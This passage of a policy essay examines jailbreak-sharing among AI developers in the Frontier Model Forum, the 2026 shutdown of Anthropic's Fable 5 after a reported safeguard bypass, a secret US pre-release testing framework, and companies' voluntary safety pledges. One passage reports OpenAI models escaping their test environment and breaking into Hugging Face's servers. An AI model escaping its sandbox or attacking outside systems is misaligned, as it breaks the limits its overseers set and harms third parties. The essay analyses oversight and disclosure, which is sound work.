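1. **The finder tells the Forum (voluntary).** It can send the exact text, a vague description or nothing.
2. **Other members test and repair their models (voluntary).** The agreement lets them use the report for this, but no published term requires them to fix the flaw or to tell the finder what they learned.
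3. **Somebody warns developers outside the Forum (voluntary).** The agreement initially covered members only. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers.
4. **Somebody tells a government (voluntary, unless the law requires an incident report).** Several developers have their own arrangements with the American institute, and the Forum is still exploring how to share with governments.
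5. **Somebody tells the public (voluntary).** The finder might publish an account after the repairs, or never.

A member that learns of the flaw through the Forum may also be less free to speak about it than the member that found it, because the nine permitted uses do not include warning a government or the public. The unpublished text may contain an exception for emergencies. If it does, the Forum would lose little by saying so.

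In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on a Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. By late Friday the government had put the model under export controls and users had lost access. The controls lasted until 30 June. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests.

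Neither account mentions the Forum's channel, and Amazon could have used it and still called Washington. A developer could conclude from the episode that it should keep rivals from learning about its flaws, since their knowledge can get its best model shut down within a day, or that it should fix reported flaws fast. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

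*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, recommends a standing process for such cases. The American institute and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and authorise public disclosure. That would take several of these decisions away from the companies, but the agencies would still depend on someone bringing them the report.

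### Do members hold back?

In February 2026, nearly a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had "successfully shared" information covered by the agreement. Examples included security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test questions for requests whose purpose could be harmless or dangerous. The Forum's May brief added that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

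There is no reason to think any of this is false, but it is hard to learn much from it. The Forum did not give the number of reports, their dates or an example of a repair. Its description would fit a busy weekly exchange or a single handover of a large file of old jailbreaks by one company equally well. Outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contributed, or whether any warning arrived in time to stop an attack.

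In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who work on testing AI safeguards, ask Forum members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. More broadly, they object that developers control nearly everything outsiders learn about jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find ways to get models to help with biological or chemical weapons, but the researchers must sign agreements that forbid them to publish without consent, even after the flaw is fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw, so that company may never hear of it unless the first passes the report on through the Forum.

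The Forum defends privacy in the May brief by arguing that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or helping a competitor. It presents reporting to an authority as the tool for oversight, and says it will publish more about its own channel. This is a good argument for withholding the content of reports and perhaps the names of the companies, but a weak one for withholding totals, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing, for example, that six companies exchanged 40 reports last year.

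Even totals would not settle whether members hold back. Suppose a company sends the Forum ten reports in a year. If it found 12 flaws that rivals needed to know about, it shared 83% of them, and if it found 100, it shared 10%. The figure that matters is

reports shared ÷ findings that the agreement covers.

Only someone who can see the company's internal records can work out the second number. An auditor with that access could publish the ratio and the typical repair time without describing any of the flaws, but would still miss flaws that the company chose not to write down.

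A common severity scale would make such figures more informative, since one universal jailbreak can matter more than 50 trivial ones. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed such a scale, modelled on the one security professionals use to rate software flaws.

An earlier draft, which Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, shows how confidentiality can affect a jailbreak's rating. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker could discover it. A technique that "is kept confidential by a trusted reporter" scores zero for discoverability. That is reasonable as an estimate of current danger, but it lets a company lower a flaw's initial score by keeping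 the finder quiet, and the score will be too low if a criminal has already found the same technique. Assessors may raise the final rating at their discretion, but this corrects the error only if they suspect that a criminal has found it.

### Why rivals might tell each other what they hide from the public

Developers want to keep a new jailbreak from attackers until they have fixed it. They also worry about lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Developers also have reputations to protect, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

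These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The danger from attackers mostly ends once every affected company has repaired its model, although nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Fear of lawsuits and bad press lasts longer, and secrecy on those grounds protects the company rather than its users. Such secrecy may still be worth tolerating if the company would otherwise tell nobody.

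The risk that a shared report leaks depends on how many recipients it has and how likely each is to leak it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company expects to gain 2 units from sharing a flaw, because others will share theirs in return, and to lose 20 if the report leaks. If five recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The expected loss is about 1 unit, so the company shares. If each recipient has a 5% chance, the chance of a leak is about 23% and the expected loss is about 4.5 units, so the company does not share.

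If the risk per recipient stays at 1% but the number of recipients increases to 20, the chance of a leak rises to about 18% and the expected loss to 3.6. The company again stays silent unless the larger group has more to offer in return. The Forum's plans to include other developers and governments could therefore make members less candid, even if every newcomer is as careful as the present members. The Forum could limit the most sensitive reports to smaller groups, but this would leave some affected companies uninformed.

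### Copying by Chinese competitors

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies have many legitimate uses for it, but the adversarial kind involves collecting answers from another company's model on a large scale, against that company's terms of service.

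Pooling information should make it easier for developers to catch someone who copies their models by asking them many questions. If the copier divides 300,000 questions evenly among three developers, each sees a customer who asked 100,000, which may not look unusual.

In June, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, argued to a congressional subcommittee that a model trained to copy another picks up the original's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If whoever made the copy then releases it for anyone to download, he said, criminals can use those abilities without interference. He also warned that rival states could use copied models against the United States.

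The companies have an equally clear commercial interest, because they spend heavily on their models and a copier can sell something similar for less. A Chinese commentary from Fudan University, which refers to the "so-called" risk of adversarial distillation, notes that an announcement about the practice also made the case for American export controls on AI chips. Chinese companies are accused of the practice, but the commentary is right that the issue has become part of a larger contest over technology.

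The cooperation probably serves both safety and the companies' commercial interests, to degrees that vary by case. The safety argument is strong when a copied model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and the copier gives it away. The argument is much weaker when the copy is a cheap translation service, or when the copier adds good safeguards, but the company whose model was copied loses business either way. It would be easier to judge the members' motive if we knew whether they pursue harmless cases as eagerly as dangerous ones, and whether they put as much effort into sharing their own flaws as into catching copiers. Neither the Forum nor the companies have published information that would settle these questions.

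### Competition law

Private meetings between rivals raise concerns under competition law because companies can use them to fix prices, divide up customers or agree not to outdo each other. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, European law has a similar ban, and a safety purpose does not automatically exempt an agreement from either.

Telling other members that a certain phrase defeats a safeguard should carry little antitrust risk, since it reveals nothing about prices or plans. Telling them that a launch will be delayed until June to fix the problem is riskier, because a rival could relax its own schedule in response. The hardest case is a joint decision by all the members to hold back their next models until they have repaired a common flaw. That might be the safest thing they could do, but it is also an agreement among competitors to withhold products. Sharing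 lists of suspected copiers is risky too, because if the companies decide together to cut off the same customers, those customers may call it a boycott.

The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance, and its narrow list of permitted uses presumably helps. Meserole nevertheless asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also asked when sensitive material that companies volunteer to the government could become public.

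His request suggests that uncertainty about the law is a real obstacle, but a company that would rather not share can also use legal caution as a respectable excuse. Publishing the agreement, with any security details removed, would let competition authorities, customers and smaller developers check that it covers what the Forum says it covers. The basic terms probably wouldn't help an attacker.

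### What cybersecurity's sharing centres can teach

American industries such as banking and power have long run information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A member that suffers an attack tells its industry's centre, which warns the other members, often without naming the victim. In 2015 Congress passed a law that shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats in approved ways. The law set its main protections to expire after about ten years. Meserole told Congress that the Forum's channel complements ISACs, and urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before building new ones.

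The comparison makes the Forum's position look stronger than it is in two respects. A bank that reports an attempted theft is usually the victim of someone else's crime, while a developer that reports a jailbreak is admitting a fault in its own product. The developer has more to fear from disclosure, so confidentiality may matter more to it, but the public also has a stronger claim to know. Anonymity is also much harder among six companies than among hundreds, because a recipient can rule out itself and the details of the flaw may identify the sender.

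The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center in the United States, which has handled software flaws since 1988, offers a different model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how it accepts a report, works with every affected company on repairs and publishes an advisory once the repairs are ready. Because secrecy has an end date, no company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar independent body for AI, which would also publish how often people find jailbreaks and how long each company takes to fix them.

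Whether confidentiality makes companies report more is difficult to measure, because nobody can count the incidents that companies keep to themselves. If reports rose from 50 to 80 a year after a centre promised secrecy, but attacks doubled from 100 to 200 in the same period, the share reported would have fallen from 50% to 40%. The Forum's May brief gives no figures for the effect. Its argument is reasonable, but it comes from companies that would prefer confidentiality whether or not it made them more candid.

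### From private exchange to industry rules

The Forum includes no regulator that companies could capture, but it influences the rules by writing early versions of them. It has published guidance on when a model's biological abilities should trigger stronger safeguards, which it describes as an emerging industry consensus, and it contributes to the work of standards bodies. It has also outlined three levels of disclosure for information from biological safety tests: public, shared with trusted experts, and private. The people who proposed these levels work with the companies whose test results would be disclosed or withheld.

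Anyone can read and criticise the guidance once it is published, but some of it relies on confidential material, like the figures that banks gave the Basel Committee. If members agree that a safeguard is impractical because of failures they described to one another in private, an outsider who wants a stricter rule cannot examine those failures. Lall argues that influence over Basel II went to whoever reached the drafters first, and this argument is stronger when the companies employ the drafters.

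The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies, all members of the Forum, plan to create their own standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If its standards are based on information members share in confidence, a government that later adopts them will need access to that information to judge whether the standards are strict enough.

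## The secret United States framework for testing AI models before release

The US government has written rules under which developers can submit frontier models for testing before release. It let invited companies read them in August 2026 and has refused to publish them. The Basel Committee keeps its members' arguments confidential but publishes the standards they agree on. The US government is also withholding the finished text, and officials' need to speak freely while drafting it cannot justify that.

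### The executive order and the summer's restrictions

President Trump ordered the work on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to create a classified method of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

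1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. It releases the model to "trusted partners", organisations that it and the government choose together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. It releases the model more widely.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as the period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have a model before the public does. A model that the government received on 1 September could reach the partners on 1 October and the public months later.

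Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes. Trump also specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The week Anthropic released Fable 5, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a directive that stopped the Commerce Department's AI institute from publishing its model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* relays the report. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the directive to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and gives national security as his reason. Thieves could learn from a report on an unreleased model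 that it is worth stealing, but developers also advertise their models' abilities, as Anthropic did in April when it announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. Without the institute's reports, the public depends more on the companies' own claims.

On 12 June, after Amazon's warning about Fable 5, the Commerce Department's export control office sent Anthropic a directive imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the company had ninety minutes to comply, and the office had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on use by foreigners, but Anthropic suspended access worldwide.

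The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls at the end of June. He said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. He also said that only approved American organisations would have Mythos 5.

OpenAI accepted limits on a model's release without any public order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.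 The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House did not name the participants, publish their terms or identify the clearinghouse's legal basis.

### What outsiders know about the framework

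On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. The official added that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

The next day, officials went through the text with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, officials said at the briefing that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it.

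Nearly everything outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from the executive order, people who attended or heard about the briefing, and a list of withheld records that the government later produced in court.

| What outsiders know | How they know it |
|---|---|
| The government gets access for up to 30 days | Executive order |
| The NSA's director sets the threshold for coverage, using classified tests | Executive order |
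| The framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks | People briefed on the August meetings |
| Developers must keep models in high-security environments and log who uses them | People briefed on the August meetings |
| Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review | People briefed on the August meetings |
| There is no process for reporting incidents to the public | Unnamed sources, in September |
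| The text is seven pages long and dates from 31 July | The government's list of withheld records |

The accounts from the August meetings in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) are probably right in outline, but the people who gave them may have been working from memory. In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had not let attendees scan or photograph the document.

Keeping the framework secret can leave unclear even simple points that anyone with the text could quickly check. According to the August report, "employees" would have limited access to a model during the review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) apparently took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company's safety researchers might lose time with a model just before its launch.

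Someone who read the framework might still not know which models it covers. Axios' sources said it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. One of them summarised the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

The framework also seems to contain at least one important policy that Trump did not announce in June. It exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the executive order does not. Officials must therefore have decided on the exemption during the private drafting. At the August briefing, they told companies that they were considering whether to include open models after all, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

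### The lawsuit and the thirty records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for both programmes. It said it did not want the classified tests or thresholds.

It argued that the matter was urgent because new models were already going through the review. Congress would also soon decide whether to renew the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law, so legislators were being asked to support a programme whose terms they had not seen.

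The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days to answer the request because it was short of resources. According to a sworn statement by Protect Democracy (2026), the White House science office could not accept attachments and asked for the request again in the body of an email. The Commerce Department's export control office and the Treasury had not acknowledged the request by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued all four.

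Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners and the records on legal authority. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full.

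Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) covers the letter and its index item by item. The index describes each withheld record without revealing its contents.

| Record | Pages | Legal exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (internal deliberation and similar privileges) |
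| Draft of the executive order, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The first of the 28 messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving who could use unreleased models before they had finished the rules for doing so. They sent more than two messages a week on average, so the arrangement was in regular use by September.

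The draft order is the only record the government offered on legal authority, and it predates the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. It includes a discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The index lists nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. The government may have no written terms, or its search may have missed them.

Some of the exemptions fit the framework badly. Exemption 1 applies only to information that officials have properly classified, and the White House official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects information that companies share about threats and defences. A procedure written by officials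 doesn't obviously qualify.

Exemption 5 is also a doubtful basis for withholding the framework, because courts generally use it to protect advice given before a decision, not the rules an agency then applies. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, but it had already shown the framework to companies.

A judge can test these claims by reading the records without making them public. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the claims by 6 November.

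### What would be dangerous to publish

According to the letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That could be true of only some parts of the scheme.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test methods. Realistic hacking tasks could teach attackers something, and a developer that knew the tasks could prepare its model for them. For example, if a model counted as covered once it completed 60 of 100 tasks, a developer could avoid review by training its model to complete only 58. But keeping the tests from the public does little to prevent this, because the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers, who have the most to gain from cheating. Secrecy is more useful against foreign governments and criminals. Protect Democracy did not ask for the tests, so the government's best argument for secrecy does not apply to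 the lawsuit.

The criteria for coverage consist of a threshold on classified tests and a written definition. A rival state might learn from the exact threshold how American officials measure danger, so there is some reason to keep it secret. The outline of the written definition has already leaked, and if the definition is as vague as Axios' sources say, an enemy would learn almost nothing from it. Developers could learn from it whether to expect a review. A public criterion is possible, since European law treats the amount of computation used to train a model as one sign that stricter duties apply.

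Naming the trusted partners is more sensitive than naming the developers, many of whom news reports have already named as attending the briefing. A list of partners would tell a spy which organisations have an unreleased model that is good at hacking, and the spy could attack whichever had the weakest defences. This danger mostly ends when the model goes on general release. By the time of the October letter, GPT-5.6 had been widely available for more than three months, so any names connected with its preview no longer needed secrecy for this reason. Names connected with Mythos 5 might still have needed it, if access remained restricted.

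The government also makes a commercial argument for withholding the partners' names, which it said it derived from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. A rival could use such a list to poach customers, so withholding the names is reasonable. But the argument does not cover the number of partners, their industries or the criteria for choosing them, which officials could publish without identifying any customer.

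Keeping the framework's legal authority secret is harder to justify. The government may have good reason to protect its lawyers' candid advice, but naming the statute it relies on would not help attackers, and it would let Congress and the courts judge whether the statute gives officials the power they are using.

If an appeal route exists, it should be the easiest detail to publish. A developer that thinks the NSA wrongly classed its model as covered has no publicly known way to challenge the decision, and neither does a hospital that wants to know why it could not become a trusted partner. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an appeal route would have to come from the framework or another law. Without one, a company's best option may be to call an official it knows, which favors companies with more government contacts.

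The companies' own behaviour that summer also makes the blanket refusal hard to justify. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what went wrong, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own reconstruction the same day. The public still cannot read the government's procedure for reviewing models, even though it has a detailed account of a real AI cyberattack.

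### Favouritism, and the opportunity for it

A company that has read the framework can set up the required storage and logs in advance and plan its launch around the review. A newcomer may not find out that its model is covered until an official calls. This is the main argument that secrecy favours incumbents. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that organisers had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

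Access was unequal. Three leading developers commented on a draft, and companies sent back "red lines" on it, but uninvited companies saw nothing. The briefing included some smaller companies, so access depended on invitation and only partly on size.

It is much less certain whether the favoured companies got better rules. The cut from 90 days to 30 gave developers what they wanted, but officials may have decided independently that 30 days was enough. The draft and the companies' comments would help show whether anything else changed at the companies' request.

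The framework exempts open models, so the burden of review falls mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models. Simple regulatory capture by these market leaders would not explain the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competitors, who make many of the best open models.

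Nvidia may have influenced the exemption. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advocates open models. He met Trump and Lutnick the week before the briefing, and Nvidia staff took part in the briefing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. This shows that Nvidia had access, but not that it obtained the exemption.

The exemption may not help makers of open models. Fortune reported a worry that customers might prefer closed models because they looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit one for review. An exemption can spare a company a burden but also deny it a useful endorsement, and companies cannot tell which effect to expect while the terms are secret.

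Early access for trusted partners creates a more direct opportunity for favouritism. A bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can find and fix its software flaws sooner, and may also be able to build new products before they do. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

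The government's explanation for withholding the partners' names suggests that officials may choose partners from developers' customer lists. If so, existing customers of the leading developers have an advantage, and an organisation that buys from a smaller company may never be considered, even if nobody intends to exclude it.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes worse hypothetical abuses. The administration could give early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

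Anthropic's treatment comes closest to a known case of possible disfavour. The company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, when the Commerce Department restricted its models. The restriction may have been retaliation, but this is unproven. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter agreeing with Anthropic that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. But Amazon's finding gave officials a security reason to act, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

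The 28 messages would make it easier to investigate favouritism, because they identify who received access. A fair test would also need the names of organisations that were refused access after asking for it, and the reasons. Without these, a list full of large banks could reflect either political connections or the amount of vulnerable software that large banks run.

### A voluntary scheme that developers may not be free to refuse

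Critics with very different politics think the scheme amounts to licensing. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had created a de facto system of involuntary approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October in the legal publication Lawfare, used similar language. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one person's argument.

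In a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a model, officials can refuse, and a developer that releases a model without permission faces consequences. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 fits the first two conditions fairly well, since the company limited the launch when officials asked and widened it when they agreed. Anthropic's experience shows that officials can remove a model from the market within hours.

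But no developer is publicly known to have suffered for declining a review under the framework, and both episodes took place before it was finished. Officials restricted Fable 5 because of a reported weakness in its safeguards, and Anthropic is not publicly reported to have skipped a required review. The evidence shows that the government could punish a refusal and that developers have good reason to think it might.

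The scheme also lacks features that make ordinary licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals in June as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable, arguing that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is a sounder basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order provided. One can accept this argument and still object to the secrecy, because officials could apply a good test unfairly.

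Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system that no statute authorizes. But that requires somebody to sue, and a developer that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model may prefer to cooperate. In that case, no court would consider whether the government had the power to ask.

Developers were already cooperating with testing before these threats. By early May several had signed agreements to let the Commerce Department's institute test their models, and in July Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Companies may cooperate because they want the government's technical help or its business. The government's leverage better explains cases where they accept something they openly dislike, as OpenAI did with the limits on GPT-5.6.

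Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs a developer 10 units in lost sales, and that refusing one creates a 20% chance of a shutdown that would cost 100. The expected cost of refusing is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the developer submits its model. It keeps its commitment because of what the government can do if it doesn't. Publishing the framework would not change that power, so it would not change the developer's decision.

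Secrecy could still affect how much a developer concedes. A developer that cannot tell what would provoke a shutdown might put the chance at 30% and accept demands that would set it back by up to 30 units, including some that are not in the framework. Officials can also make such demands without defending them in public, as the White House did when it asked developers to keep new models from Britain's institute.

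The order already calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property when the government has access to a model. This addresses the argument, which supporters of confidentiality might make, that developers will tell testers more in confidence. Those protections can cover a developer's secrets without covering the government's own procedure. They also don't address a more serious obstacle to candour, the risk that a developer may lose its product for weeks if it reports a dangerous flaw. A published rule on when officials will restrict a model, and how a developer can get the restriction lifted, might do more to encourage honest reports.

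Secrecy probably makes the framework less effective for companies that were not briefed on it. Semafor reported industry concern that firms might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. The government has the least leverage over small developers it has not yet noticed, and those developers cannot follow rules they have not seen.

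## Public pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Developers have also made public safety promises. The most important are the eight commitments to the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Companies and governments settled the wording largely in private and then published it. Under the American testing framework, by contrast, companies are following a text that the public may not see.

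People who favour publishing such promises expect embarrassment to enforce them. In rough terms,

expected cost of breaking a pledge = chance that outsiders can establish the breach × damage to the company if they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 50 units by keeping a promise and 100 if outsiders established that it had broken the promise. If they have a 30% chance of establishing a breach, the company expects to lose only 30 by breaking the promise, so it breaks it. At 60%, it expects to lose 60, so it keeps the promise. The chance is higher when the text is published and lower when the wording is vague.

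### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The original text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangers, with help from outside experts;
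2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated images and sound;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. support research on risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

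Some of these pledges are much easier to check than others. In the sixth, companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", and a missing report is easy to notice. In the seventh, they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done.

The phrase "within scope" is also ambiguous. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every major model since then, but if the frontier moves, a company whose new model is slightly weaker than its best rival's does not have to report on it. The September version instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model, so a company that trailed its rivals could still have to report.

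The text of the commitments contains no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty for breaking them. The White House called them "only a first step" and expected law to follow. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, predicted that the White House and the companies could easily declare success without the companies doing much new.

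### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study of all 16 signatories by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most thorough test of that prediction. They divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, using the original wording, and gave a company one point for each one it had published enough evidence to show it had kept. They counted only material that the company itself had released by the end of 2024.

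Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, so even careful readers with the same documents often could not tell at first whether a company had kept a pledge.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

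The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%. Half of the signatories raised that average because they made no models that produce images or sound and got the points automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws had the second lowest, 34%. That score is harder to excuse on security grounds, since a reward works only if people know about it.

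Every company got the point for joining a forum where members could exchange information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the American AI institute. Only seven could show that a forum they had joined shared information about risks, so a signatory could keep a precise promise without achieving much of its purpose.

The scores measure published evidence, so they can miss promises that companies kept in private. Roughly,

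score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that the company documented publicly.

Apple's score of four points out of 30 could mean that it kept four promises and documented them all, or that it kept 27 and documented only four. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish evidence. A company may also have good reason to keep secret how it protects its model weights. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the three parts of the commitment to protect them, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

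Some scores may be too generous because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also acted against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also do not show that the pledge changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other signatories 41%, but the Forum's members are also large developers with the staff to write safety reports. To measure the effect of signing, a researcher would need to know what each company was already doing in June 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report after about six months on what they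 did about each promise. Such reports would help most if companies also had to describe what they were doing before they signed.

### Seoul: a promise with a date

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more definite. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, and four joined later. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, Emirati and European companies as well as American ones. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

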